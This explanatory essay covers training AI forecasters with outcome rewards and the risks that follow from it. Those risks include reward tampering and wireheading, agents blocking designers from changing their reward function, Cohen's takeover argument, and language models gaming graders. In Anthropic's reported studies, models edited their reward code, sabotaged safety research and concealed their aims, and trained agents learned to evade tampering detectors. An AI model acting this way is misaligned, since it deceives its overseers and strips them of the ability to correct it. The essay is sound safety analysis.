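RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the right-or-wrong reward increased the untrained model's calibration error, while RLCR halved it to 0.21. That still leaves an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so users can't assume that calibration learned on one task carries over to another.

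The proof behind RLCR also covers only the best possible model, not how training reaches it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that in overconfident models, changes that raise accuracy tend to worsen calibration, so it separates the training signals for the two.

### Learning from real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about events that had not yet happened at the date of the forecast, whereas HotpotQA comes with an answer key. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting market for future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model output a probability and received the negative Brier score as its reward. The questions were in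 chronological order, and the model saw each one only once because repeated passes let it memorise the outcomes. They trained a second version on these questions plus 100,000 automatically generated ones.

The team tested the models on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
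| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model overtook o1, a much larger model that was among the best available at the time of the tests. The market remained well ahead of both.

One step in the training algorithm could have ruined the result by pushing forecasts to extremes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, draws several forecasts for each question, subtracts their average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance. Without the division, the share of extreme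 forecasts fell to 7.9%.

When an event has a 90% chance and the sampled forecasts cluster near 0.9, a slightly higher forecast improves the Brier score a little if the event happens and worsens it by nine times as much if it doesn't. Because the event is nine times as likely to happen as not, these effects balance and the forecast stays at 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both outcomes equal weight, so the more common outcome dominates and training pushes the forecast towards 1. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traced overconfidence in GRPO to this step and found that proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't divide in this way, produced well-calibrated models. A proper score therefore guarantees honest forecasts only if training preserves the relative sizes of its penalties.

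Turtel's model received its headlines ready-made, whereas an agent usually has to find its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a 106-billion-parameter model to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event at several dates before it resolved. They divide the shortfall in its score into an information gap, for useful evidence the agent didn't find, and a reporting gap, for probabilities that don't match the evidence it did find. Training on about 1,000 events cut its Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626, with improvements in both gaps. (Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors for all of them, so these numbers are not comparable with Turtel's.)

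Both studies replayed past events, whereas *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updated agents as events resolved. At 8 p.m. each day, the system issued 500 questions about events due by the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would be 84–85°F. An agent had to search the web at least once before stating a probability. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looked up the results, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the agent's weights. The team trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters this way for eight days. When they tested each day's versions on the same 500 questions, accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day.

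The system discarded about 36% of questions because it could not find their results at the scheduled time. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the agents learn little about them. The agents could also look up prediction-market prices, so some of the improvement may come from learning to copy other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues did not compare daily updates with the same amount of training on past events. Their experiment shows that a live loop can improve a forecaster, but Turtel and colleagues improved one without updating it after training.

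### What a single outcome can teach

A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 70% chance will look wrong three times in ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the problem with a fair coin. The right forecast is 50%, but on any single toss, a forecast that leans toward the side that comes up gets a better reward. In a test with 512 training examples, a model that learned from random outcomes reached about 65% correctness, compared with 75% for one that learned from the underlying probabilities. Training a model only to format its answers properly gave 67.5%, so the random outcomes did not help in this small test. With a proper scoring rule, luck averages out over enough events, which is one reason forecasting studies use so many questions.

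Luck can also affect how a model reasons. The model typically writes out its reasoning before giving a probability, and training reinforces all of it. If an unlikely merger goes through, training strengthens every argument that led to a high forecast, including the bad ones. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise the result instead of weighing the evidence available at the time. They note that market prices could serve as a less random target, but that these prices include traders' errors and herd behaviour.

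In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report that training on the Brier score made calibration worse in practice, which they attribute to both random outcomes and damage to the model's reasoning. To forecast the chances of winning in American football, they rewarded the model for matching how often teams had won from similar positions in the past, rather than scoring it on the result of one game. They also blocked updates to the reasoning text. The resulting forecasts were as well calibrated as the betting market's. This method needs many similar past cases, which are available for football but not for most mergers or elections.

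Other evidence suggests that training on outcomes can improve reasoning. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), this training raised a model's ratings for using an explicit forecasting method from 0.25 to 0.96 and for refining its uncertainty from 0.33 to 1.00. Its rating for linking evidence to outcomes rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. The model's written reasoning became more like a good forecaster's, but this doesn't show that the reasoning produced the forecast.

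In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of language models trained for forecasting shows what influenced their forecasts. They removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. When a larger model had to answer immediately, it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning on 67% of questions, with nearly the same confidence. A person who reads the reasoning to check a forecast may therefore miss what influenced it.

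The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a forecast would prove right. Its calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time. The paper's title suggests that the model knows more than it tells, but the evidence is mixed. The probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. Because it had learned from a record of right and wrong forecasts, part of its advantage may come from correcting the model's overconfidence. Either way, a developer can use outcomes to correct a model's confidence without changing its weights.

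### When the forecast changes the event

The theory of proper scoring assumes that a forecast has no effect on what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. A delivery forecast in a private log satisfies the assumption, but a newspaper's forecast of a bank run does not, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) named the general problem and studied what happens when a model's predictions change the data it will later face.

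Suppose that when a newspaper publishes a forecast p of a bank run, the probability of the run becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0% makes the true chance 20%, and a forecast of 100% makes it 80%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once people have read it, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The expected Brier score again has two parts, the forecast's error and the unpredictability of the event.

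| Published forecast p | Resulting probability q | Error (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected score for a forecast of p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest, and therefore worst, at the honest forecast of 0.5. A false forecast of 0 or 1 adds some error, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the score by more than the error raises it. Forecasts of 0 and 1 get the same expected score, even though the first calms depositors and the second helps ruin the bank.

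Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem is general. For every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only fixed point does not get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For events with two outcomes, a score can be designed to keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided a limit on the forecast's influence is known. But the penalty for the same small error must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, which makes the score impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model,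 which allow a simple class of scores to remove the incentive to manipulate.

The training method also matters. Suppose the newspaper first forecasts 90% for a series of similar banks and finds that 74% suffer runs. If it then publishes 74% to match that record, the rate falls to 64.4%, and repeated refitting brings both the forecast and the rate towards 50%. Each refit treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so it does not account for how a different forecast would have changed them. Perdomo and colleagues show that such retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not react too strongly to the model, but may otherwise fail to converge.

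Trial and error can teach a model to make unjustified forecasts if each forecast affects its own outcome. In FutureWorld, GRPO compared four forecasts of the same event against a single outcome, so a forecast could not gain an advantage over the others by changing that outcome. By contrast, a personal assistant might tell each of a thousand users how likely they are to finish a course. Each user hears one forecast and then acts, and the assistant's reward depends on the result. If confident forecasts tend to come true, training will reinforce them even when they were unjustified. Recommendation feeds that change their audience's tastes raise a similar problem.

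An honest forecaster can still face a troubling choice about which outcome to bring about. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, any of three forecasts for a bank run, 10%, 60% or 90%, would prove accurate once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the forecaster could score equally well by making the run unlikely or by making it very likely.

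### Outcomes of the actions not taken

Like the shoppers in the hindsight study, an agent that acts on its forecasts sees results only for the options it chooses. If a reliable supplier's first delivery happens to be late, the purchasing agent may lower its estimate of that supplier's reliability and never order from it again, so the estimate never recovers. Polymarket questions don't have this problem, because they resolve regardless of what the model predicts.

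A proper score can also reward an agent for steering people away from the better option. Suppose supplier A delivers on time 60% of the time and supplier B only 5%, and the office orders from whichever has the higher forecast. If the agent forecasts honestly, the office picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If the agent instead gives A a 4% chance, the office picks B, which is almost certain to be late, and the expected score improves to 0.0475. Because the office never orders from A, it can't check the false forecast against a result.

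Oesterheld and colleagues describe earlier research on decision markets, where forecasts guide a choice, that found the same incentive. One proposed remedy is to make some choices at random, so that any forecast might be tested. Scores for rarely chosen options must then count for more to make up for their rarity. An office buying chairs can do this by occasionally ordering from a supplier it expects to be late. But a hospital cannot give patients a treatment that its doctors believe is worse just to remove that incentive from a forecasting system.

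### Predicting events and knowing what people value

FutureWorld's questions include the price of hogs in China and the words Google's executives will use on an earnings call. An agent could learn to forecast these well without learning anything about which outcomes people would prefer. Even when the goal is clear, forecasting skill doesn't translate directly into good decisions. Xu and colleagues point to the M6 forecasting competition, which highlighted the difference between predicting well and investing profitably. Turtel's model made money in simulated bets against Polymarket even though the market's forecasts were better.

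Developers could ask an agent to predict people's judgements instead. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) examines ChaosNLI, a language-understanding dataset in which many people label each item and often disagree. In theory, a Brier reward is highest when the model reports the full spread of labels, while a right-or-wrong reward is highest when it gives the most common label. The Brier reward showed no clear practical advantage in the experiments. A model that learned the spread could still tell its user that opinion is divided 60 to 40, but it would have no basis for deciding whether the minority should have a veto.

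Uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason to accept correction, but scoring its delivery forecasts does not train that kind of uncertainty. If the purchasing agent predicts the manager's satisfaction scores, it can become perfectly calibrated while sending flattering notes to raise those scores, because it has learned to include the notes' effect in its predictions.

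## Tampering with the reward signal

A score for forecasts is useful only if the record of what happened is accurate. If the purchasing agent can write to the delivery log, it can predict that an order of chairs will arrive by Friday, enter Friday as the delivery date and get a perfect Brier score while the chairs are still in a warehouse. Any reward that depends on measured results has the same weakness.

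*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of a board-game program tampering with the sensor that counts its score, and warned that an agent that finds such an easy source of reward is unlikely to stop using it. Researchers often call this wireheading, a name that recalls 1950s experiments in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat or sleep.

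### A ten-day example

Suppose the purchasing agent has ten days of work ahead. Each day of honest buying is worth 1 point to the office, and the score record shows 1. The agent needs two days to gain control of the record, and on those days it buys nothing and the record shows 0. After that, the agent still buys nothing, but the record shows 5 a day whatever happens in the office.

| Plan | Record, days 1–2 | Record, days 3–10 | Measured total | True total |
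|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 2 × 1 | 8 × 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Tampering | 2 × 0 | 8 × 5 | 40 | 0 |

Training based only on the record will reward tampering with 40 points and honest work with 10. Over T days, tampering earns 5(T − 2) points and honest work earns T, so tampering earns more whenever at least three days remain. An agent that counted only the next two days would keep buying chairs, because tampering would earn it 0 points and honest work 2.

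Penalties deter tampering only if inspectors catch most of it. If an inspector catches tampering with probability d and cancels the whole total, tampering is worth 40(1 − d) on average, which drops below 10 only when d exceeds 75%. If the agent could make the record show 50 a day, d would have to exceed 97.5%.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find where such incentives come from. These diagrams contain the agent's decisions, facts about the world and the rewards that the agent maximises, with arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it cannot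 prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

The office wants the agent to earn its reward along the path A → S → R, where the agent's action, A, changes the office's state, S, which determines the reward, R. But a computer program calculates the reward, and the agent's actions may also change that program's settings, Θ, which adds the path A → Θ → R. Everitt and colleagues call using this second path "reward function tampering". It includes rewriting the program and interfering with the feedback that people use to train or update it.

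The program also needs information about the office, such as survey replies or camera images. An agent can leave the program unchanged but give it false information, which is input tampering. In the diagram, the action changes how the observations O relate to the real state, and the observations then change the reward. The purchasing agent would tamper with the function by editing the code that turns satisfaction scores into rewards, and with the input by changing a 6 to an 8 in the spreadsheet that the code reads.

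Real cases can be hard to classify. In the discussion below Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, a commenter recalled a model that was supposed to speed up a program but altered the timer instead. Another commenter considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera. The distinction between tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs still matters to engineers, because a fix for one may not prevent the other.

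### Judging plans by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy for function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. In the ten-day example, that function counts useful purchases, so honest work scores 10 and taking over the record scores 0. A rewritten function would give higher numbers later, but the agent doesn't use it when choosing a plan today.

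Another problem arises when the designers themselves want to change the reward function. Suppose the office plans to reward the agent from day 4 for repairing old chairs, which today's function values at 0. The agent can block the change by spending a day on it. Everitt and colleagues call one variant of the design "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) because it takes into account that a new function will change its later behaviour. By today's function, this agent expects 3 points if it accepts the change and 9 if it blocks it, so it chooses to block it. An agent with no incentive to fake its score can therefore still have an incentive to stop its designers from changing its reward function.

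The other variant, "TI-ignoring", plans as if it will pursue today's function for all ten days. It expects 10 points if it leaves the designers alone and 9 if it spends a day blocking them, so it leaves them alone. When the designers change the function, it starts repairing chairs.

Everitt and colleagues show the same contrast in a small grid game. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain squares. A standard reinforcement-learning agent changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent makes no effort to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

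A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to protect its reward function from change, whether accidental or made by its designers. The better choice therefore depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes or about losing the ability to change the function themselves. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results without anyone having chosen. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best choices will follow, may ignore future changes to the function. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may take them into account.

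The guarantees assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not its own future settings. For the TI-considering agent, it must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. The design also requires an agent that can predict the results of its plans and score them before acting. Most language model training instead reinforces whatever earned a recorded reward.

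Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from faking its inputs, because the function would give a fake picture of a diamond the same reward as a real one. One answer is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has stuck a picture over its camera may still represent where the real diamonds are, because it needs this information to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. But the reward function must read those beliefs correctly, and further training can change how a network encodes them, which is a particular problem for an agent that never stops learning. Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward that depends on the agent's full history of actions and observations. This could reward only honest behaviour, but designers who could specify that behaviour exactly would have little need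 to train an agent to find it.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent can influence every channel of feedback. In their method, a supervisor rates how desirable an action is overall, including its long-term effects. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust the probability of the rated action.

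Suppose the purchasing agent buys honestly half the time and tampers half the time. The manager's true rating is 1 for honest buying and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 5 to whatever rating the system records that day. If the manager rates the action the agent takes, the system records 1 for honest buying and 5 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, half the ratings of each action are recorded on days when the agent tampers. The average recorded rating is then 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for honest buying and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for tampering. Tampering inflates both averages equally, so honest buying keeps its one-point lead and training favours it.

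The team tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent can change its own feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
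| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, the agent disturbed a block in about 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from it. Decoupling brought tampering down to that level, but most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to travel to a block to tamper later, though it may still tamper with one on its way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect will depend on how often a task offers such opportunities. MONA, a later training method, also combines short-sighted optimisation with approval.

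Using a detector to police tampering can fail because an agent can learn to evade it. When the researchers tested the detector on a separately trained agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But when they made the detector's output part of the reward, a new agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. The researchers suggest that developers could use a detector to decide whether to release an agent, but this works poorly if the agent learned to evade the same detector during training.

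Decoupled approval also relies on demanding assumptions. The proofs assume that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings. They describe "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, if the purchasing agent sends the manager a flattering note that also praises the usefulness of notes, the rating of notes rises but the rating of chairs does not. The method also assumes accurate ratings. In the experiments, these came from a network that had been trained on the true reward and could already do the task.

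A human supervisor would have to predict the long-term effects of an action that nobody took. Such prejudgement imposes the limit on performance that Silver and Sutton want to remove. The supervisor can still give feedback while the agent is deployed, but this feedback no longer comes from consequences.

### The dispute over whether agents will want reward

These remedies address an incentive that an agent may never act on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would act on it. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them. The agent has to work out what that something is, and it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, a hypothesis that no observation can refute.

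In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. It can test which one determines its reward by putting a paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will then try to control what the camera sees. Because it can always use more energy to protect the camera, it ends up competing with humanity for all available energy.

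A fairly small doubt can make the test worthwhile. Suppose the purchasing agent assigns probability p to its reward following the record, and 1 − p to its reward following the office's real benefit. The agent spends two days gaining control of the record and a third seeing whether its reward rises. If the reward rises, the total is 40. Otherwise, the agent goes back to buying and earns 7 in the remaining days. The test has a higher expected reward than ten days of honest work when 40p + 7(1 − p) > 10, or when p is above about 9%.

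*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result among the hypotheses it finds plausible. By that rule, the test is worth at most 7 and honest work is worth 10, so the agent keeps buying. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including risk aversion, imitating people and planning over short horizons, but they have concerns about all of them.

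The argument assumes an agent that plans rationally over the long term, has no strong built-in convictions about what its reward means, and can gain enough power to defeat human resistance. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would kill everyone, and puts the probability of that catastrophe above 35%.

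In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes this kind of argument's assumption that training with reward makes an agent seek reward. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The update does not give the robot the goal of receiving reward. If the robot later understands that a person presses a button to reinforce it, it still has no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced thoughts about the button. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about many other things.

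Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising policy do not refute his argument, because they typically assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A person can know a drug would be intensely rewarding and decline to try it. A commenter on Cohen's essay makes the same point with the example of a monk who refuses narcotics because they would replace his current goals.

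Turner limits his claim to training that directly reinforces a policy, such as proximal policy optimisation. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum, reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. An agent that searches through plans for the one with the highest predicted reward fits Cohen's description better than Turner's. So the two sides disagree partly about which systems developers will build.

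In his later post, Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. He still predicts that this pursuit won't arise spontaneously. He also points out that what people call reward hacking in current models is almost always an unintended solution to a task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. One reply takes a middle position, suggesting that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to passing the checks than to doing what people intended, but wouldn't short-circuit the reward itself if they could.

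Turner's argument is less reassuring for an agent that learns in use, because it can learn to tamper by trial and error. Even if it accidentally changes its own score only once in 100,000 orders, it is almost certain to do so at least once in a million. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. His essay also quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. The TI-considering agent blocks its designers for the same reason, and it too doesn't seek reward for its own sake.

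### Gaming graders that never change

Agents can game fixed automatic graders as well as frozen reward models, so the danger is not limited to live learning. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems, with a deliberate loophole that let the model get credit without solving them. The measured reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 training steps. The true reward, scored with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two.

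As a remedy, the team trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights moved, and restricted later updates to those directions. True reward then stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This preliminary result covers only one small model and one kind of loophole, and the method needs clean examples from the start. But it suggests that limiting how a model can change can help even when its grader is faulty.

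The loophole was a flaw in the task, and the model did not alter the grader. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that developers can fix a loophole by specifying the reward better, but to prevent tampering they must build systems in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. The risk of tampering grows as agents get access to more tools. Wang and colleagues treat changes to tests, logs and other parts of the environment as the most advanced of four levels of reward hacking, and associate them with coding agents and other systems that can act on their surroundings.

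In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Each game has an observed reward, and the games about misspecified goals also have a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one of these, the agent can water tomatoes or step on a square that makes every tomato look watered, which is a simple form of input tampering. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, whereas Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

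None of the models had been trained on the games, and the prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so some of the gap may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing game, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48 without that instruction. Confusion could also produce good scores. The Thinking model did very well in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, but only because it mistook the off-switch square for an object to collect.

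Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Training raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough to find a high-reward strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, larger models, and more precise credit for individual actions all failed to solve the problem.

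### From small cheats to wider misbehaviour

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether milder forms of gaming lead to tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained models on a sequence of increasingly serious exploits, which began with agreeing with a user's political views and later included falsifying a checklist of completed work. They then gave the models a task outside their training, in which the models could edit the code that calculated their reward. The models edited it fewer than 50 times in about 33,000 trials, and occasionally also changed a test that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials. Further training against the milder exploits reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

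Turner thinks the low rate supports his view, since the models nearly always left a plainly faulty reward function alone. But their training had never rewarded editing that code, so even a low rate shows that gaming can carry over to tampering. If a deployed agent kept learning from such episodes, the rate might rise.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025, found a much wider effect. When a model learned to exploit its training tasks, other kinds of misbehaviour increased at the same time. The researchers had given a pretrained model information about possible reward hacks, through extra documents or its prompt, and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. In a test where the model worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12%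 of the time. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims.

Standard safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only the chats could therefore have frozen and released a misaligned model. The team had given the model knowledge of the hacks and selected tasks that were vulnerable to them, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

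Preventing the model from hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did safety training that covered a greater variety of situations. The most surprising mitigation was "inoculation prompting", which adds a statement to the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because training no longer linked hacking with defying people's wishes.

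Inoculation suits an agent that trains in one setting and works in another, because the developer can remove the permission before release. An agent that learns while it works has no gap between training and use. The office can't tell its purchasing agent that fake scores are acceptable while relying on it to buy chairs. A training program might add the permission to the logged prompts just before each update, but the agent would already have faked the scores.

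## Recommender systems that shape the people they learn from

An agent that cannot alter the record of its reward may still be able to change the person whose reactions determine that reward. Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user, are the longest-running example. They learn from clicks, likes and viewing time, and what they show people affects what those people click on later.

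This loop can affect people in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a user watches a baking video that a video site recommended. First, the site narrows what it shows to more baking and less of everything else, so the user has fewer chances to reveal an interest in chess. Second, the site may do better if the user becomes a keener baker, because keen bakers watch a lot and are easy to predict. Training that rewards this result creates an incentive to change the user's preferences. Third, popular baking videos may often include complaints about food regulations, so the user's politics may shift as a side effect, even though the site gains nothing from it. Any fixed ranking that favoured those videos would have the same side effect, even if the system did not learn.

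### How past clicks limit later ones

A recommender gets no clicks on things it does not show. If it stops showing chess videos after the user ignores one, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, just as the purchasing agent never finds out that a supplier it abandoned is reliable. The user's interests may then change to match the selection. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls the limited selection a filter bubble and the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interests an echo chamber.

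In their simulation, a number μ represents the user's interest in an item. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0. Each time the user sees the item, μ rises by an amount δ if they click and falls by δ if they don't. Repeated showings therefore tend to strengthen a mild like or dislike. If δ is 0.01, 200 showings raise the chance of a click from 73% to roughly 91% for an item that starts at μ = 1, and lower it from 27% to about 9% for an item that starts at μ = −1.

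Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item can drift without limit under mild conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that an interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and an interest below it always has a chance of falling further. When they hold, a recommender can prevent the drift only by limiting the total number of times it shows the item. Otherwise it can control only the speed of the drift, and even random recommendations cause slow drift.

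Each of five recommenders showed a simulated user 5 out of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. Each item had its own δ. The user's interests drifted most slowly when the recommender chose at random. They drifted faster with two learning algorithms that deliberately try uncertain items, and faster still with an "oracle" that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five. They drifted fastest with an "optimal oracle" that showed the five items with the largest δ. With every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most.

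The drift was therefore faster when the recommender knew the user better. The optimal oracle does not learn, since it shows the same five items throughout. In this model, a frozen recommender can narrow a person's interests faster than one that keeps learning, because the learning algorithms still try other items.

Jiang and colleagues suggest two remedies, continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items. A little exploration sped up the oracle's drift, because it helped the oracle find items with stronger reinforcement, and only larger amounts slowed it down. New items, if they arrived fast enough, stopped the drift for the random recommender and both learning algorithms, but not for either oracle.

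The model leaves out boredom and treats items and users as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this independence contradicts collaborative filtering, a common technique that recommends to each person what similar people liked. Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the range of films the site MovieLens recommended to users narrowed over time, and a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that Facebook users' own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

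### How a training method can expose an incentive

A recommender that developers score on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads to the second behavior. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, such as a change in who uses a news site or what they like. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click cannot learn that today's article makes next month's clicks easier to predict.

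In a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against its own previous choice. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. The agent's objective counts only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is unwanted here because it represents giving up a click now to make the user easier to please later.

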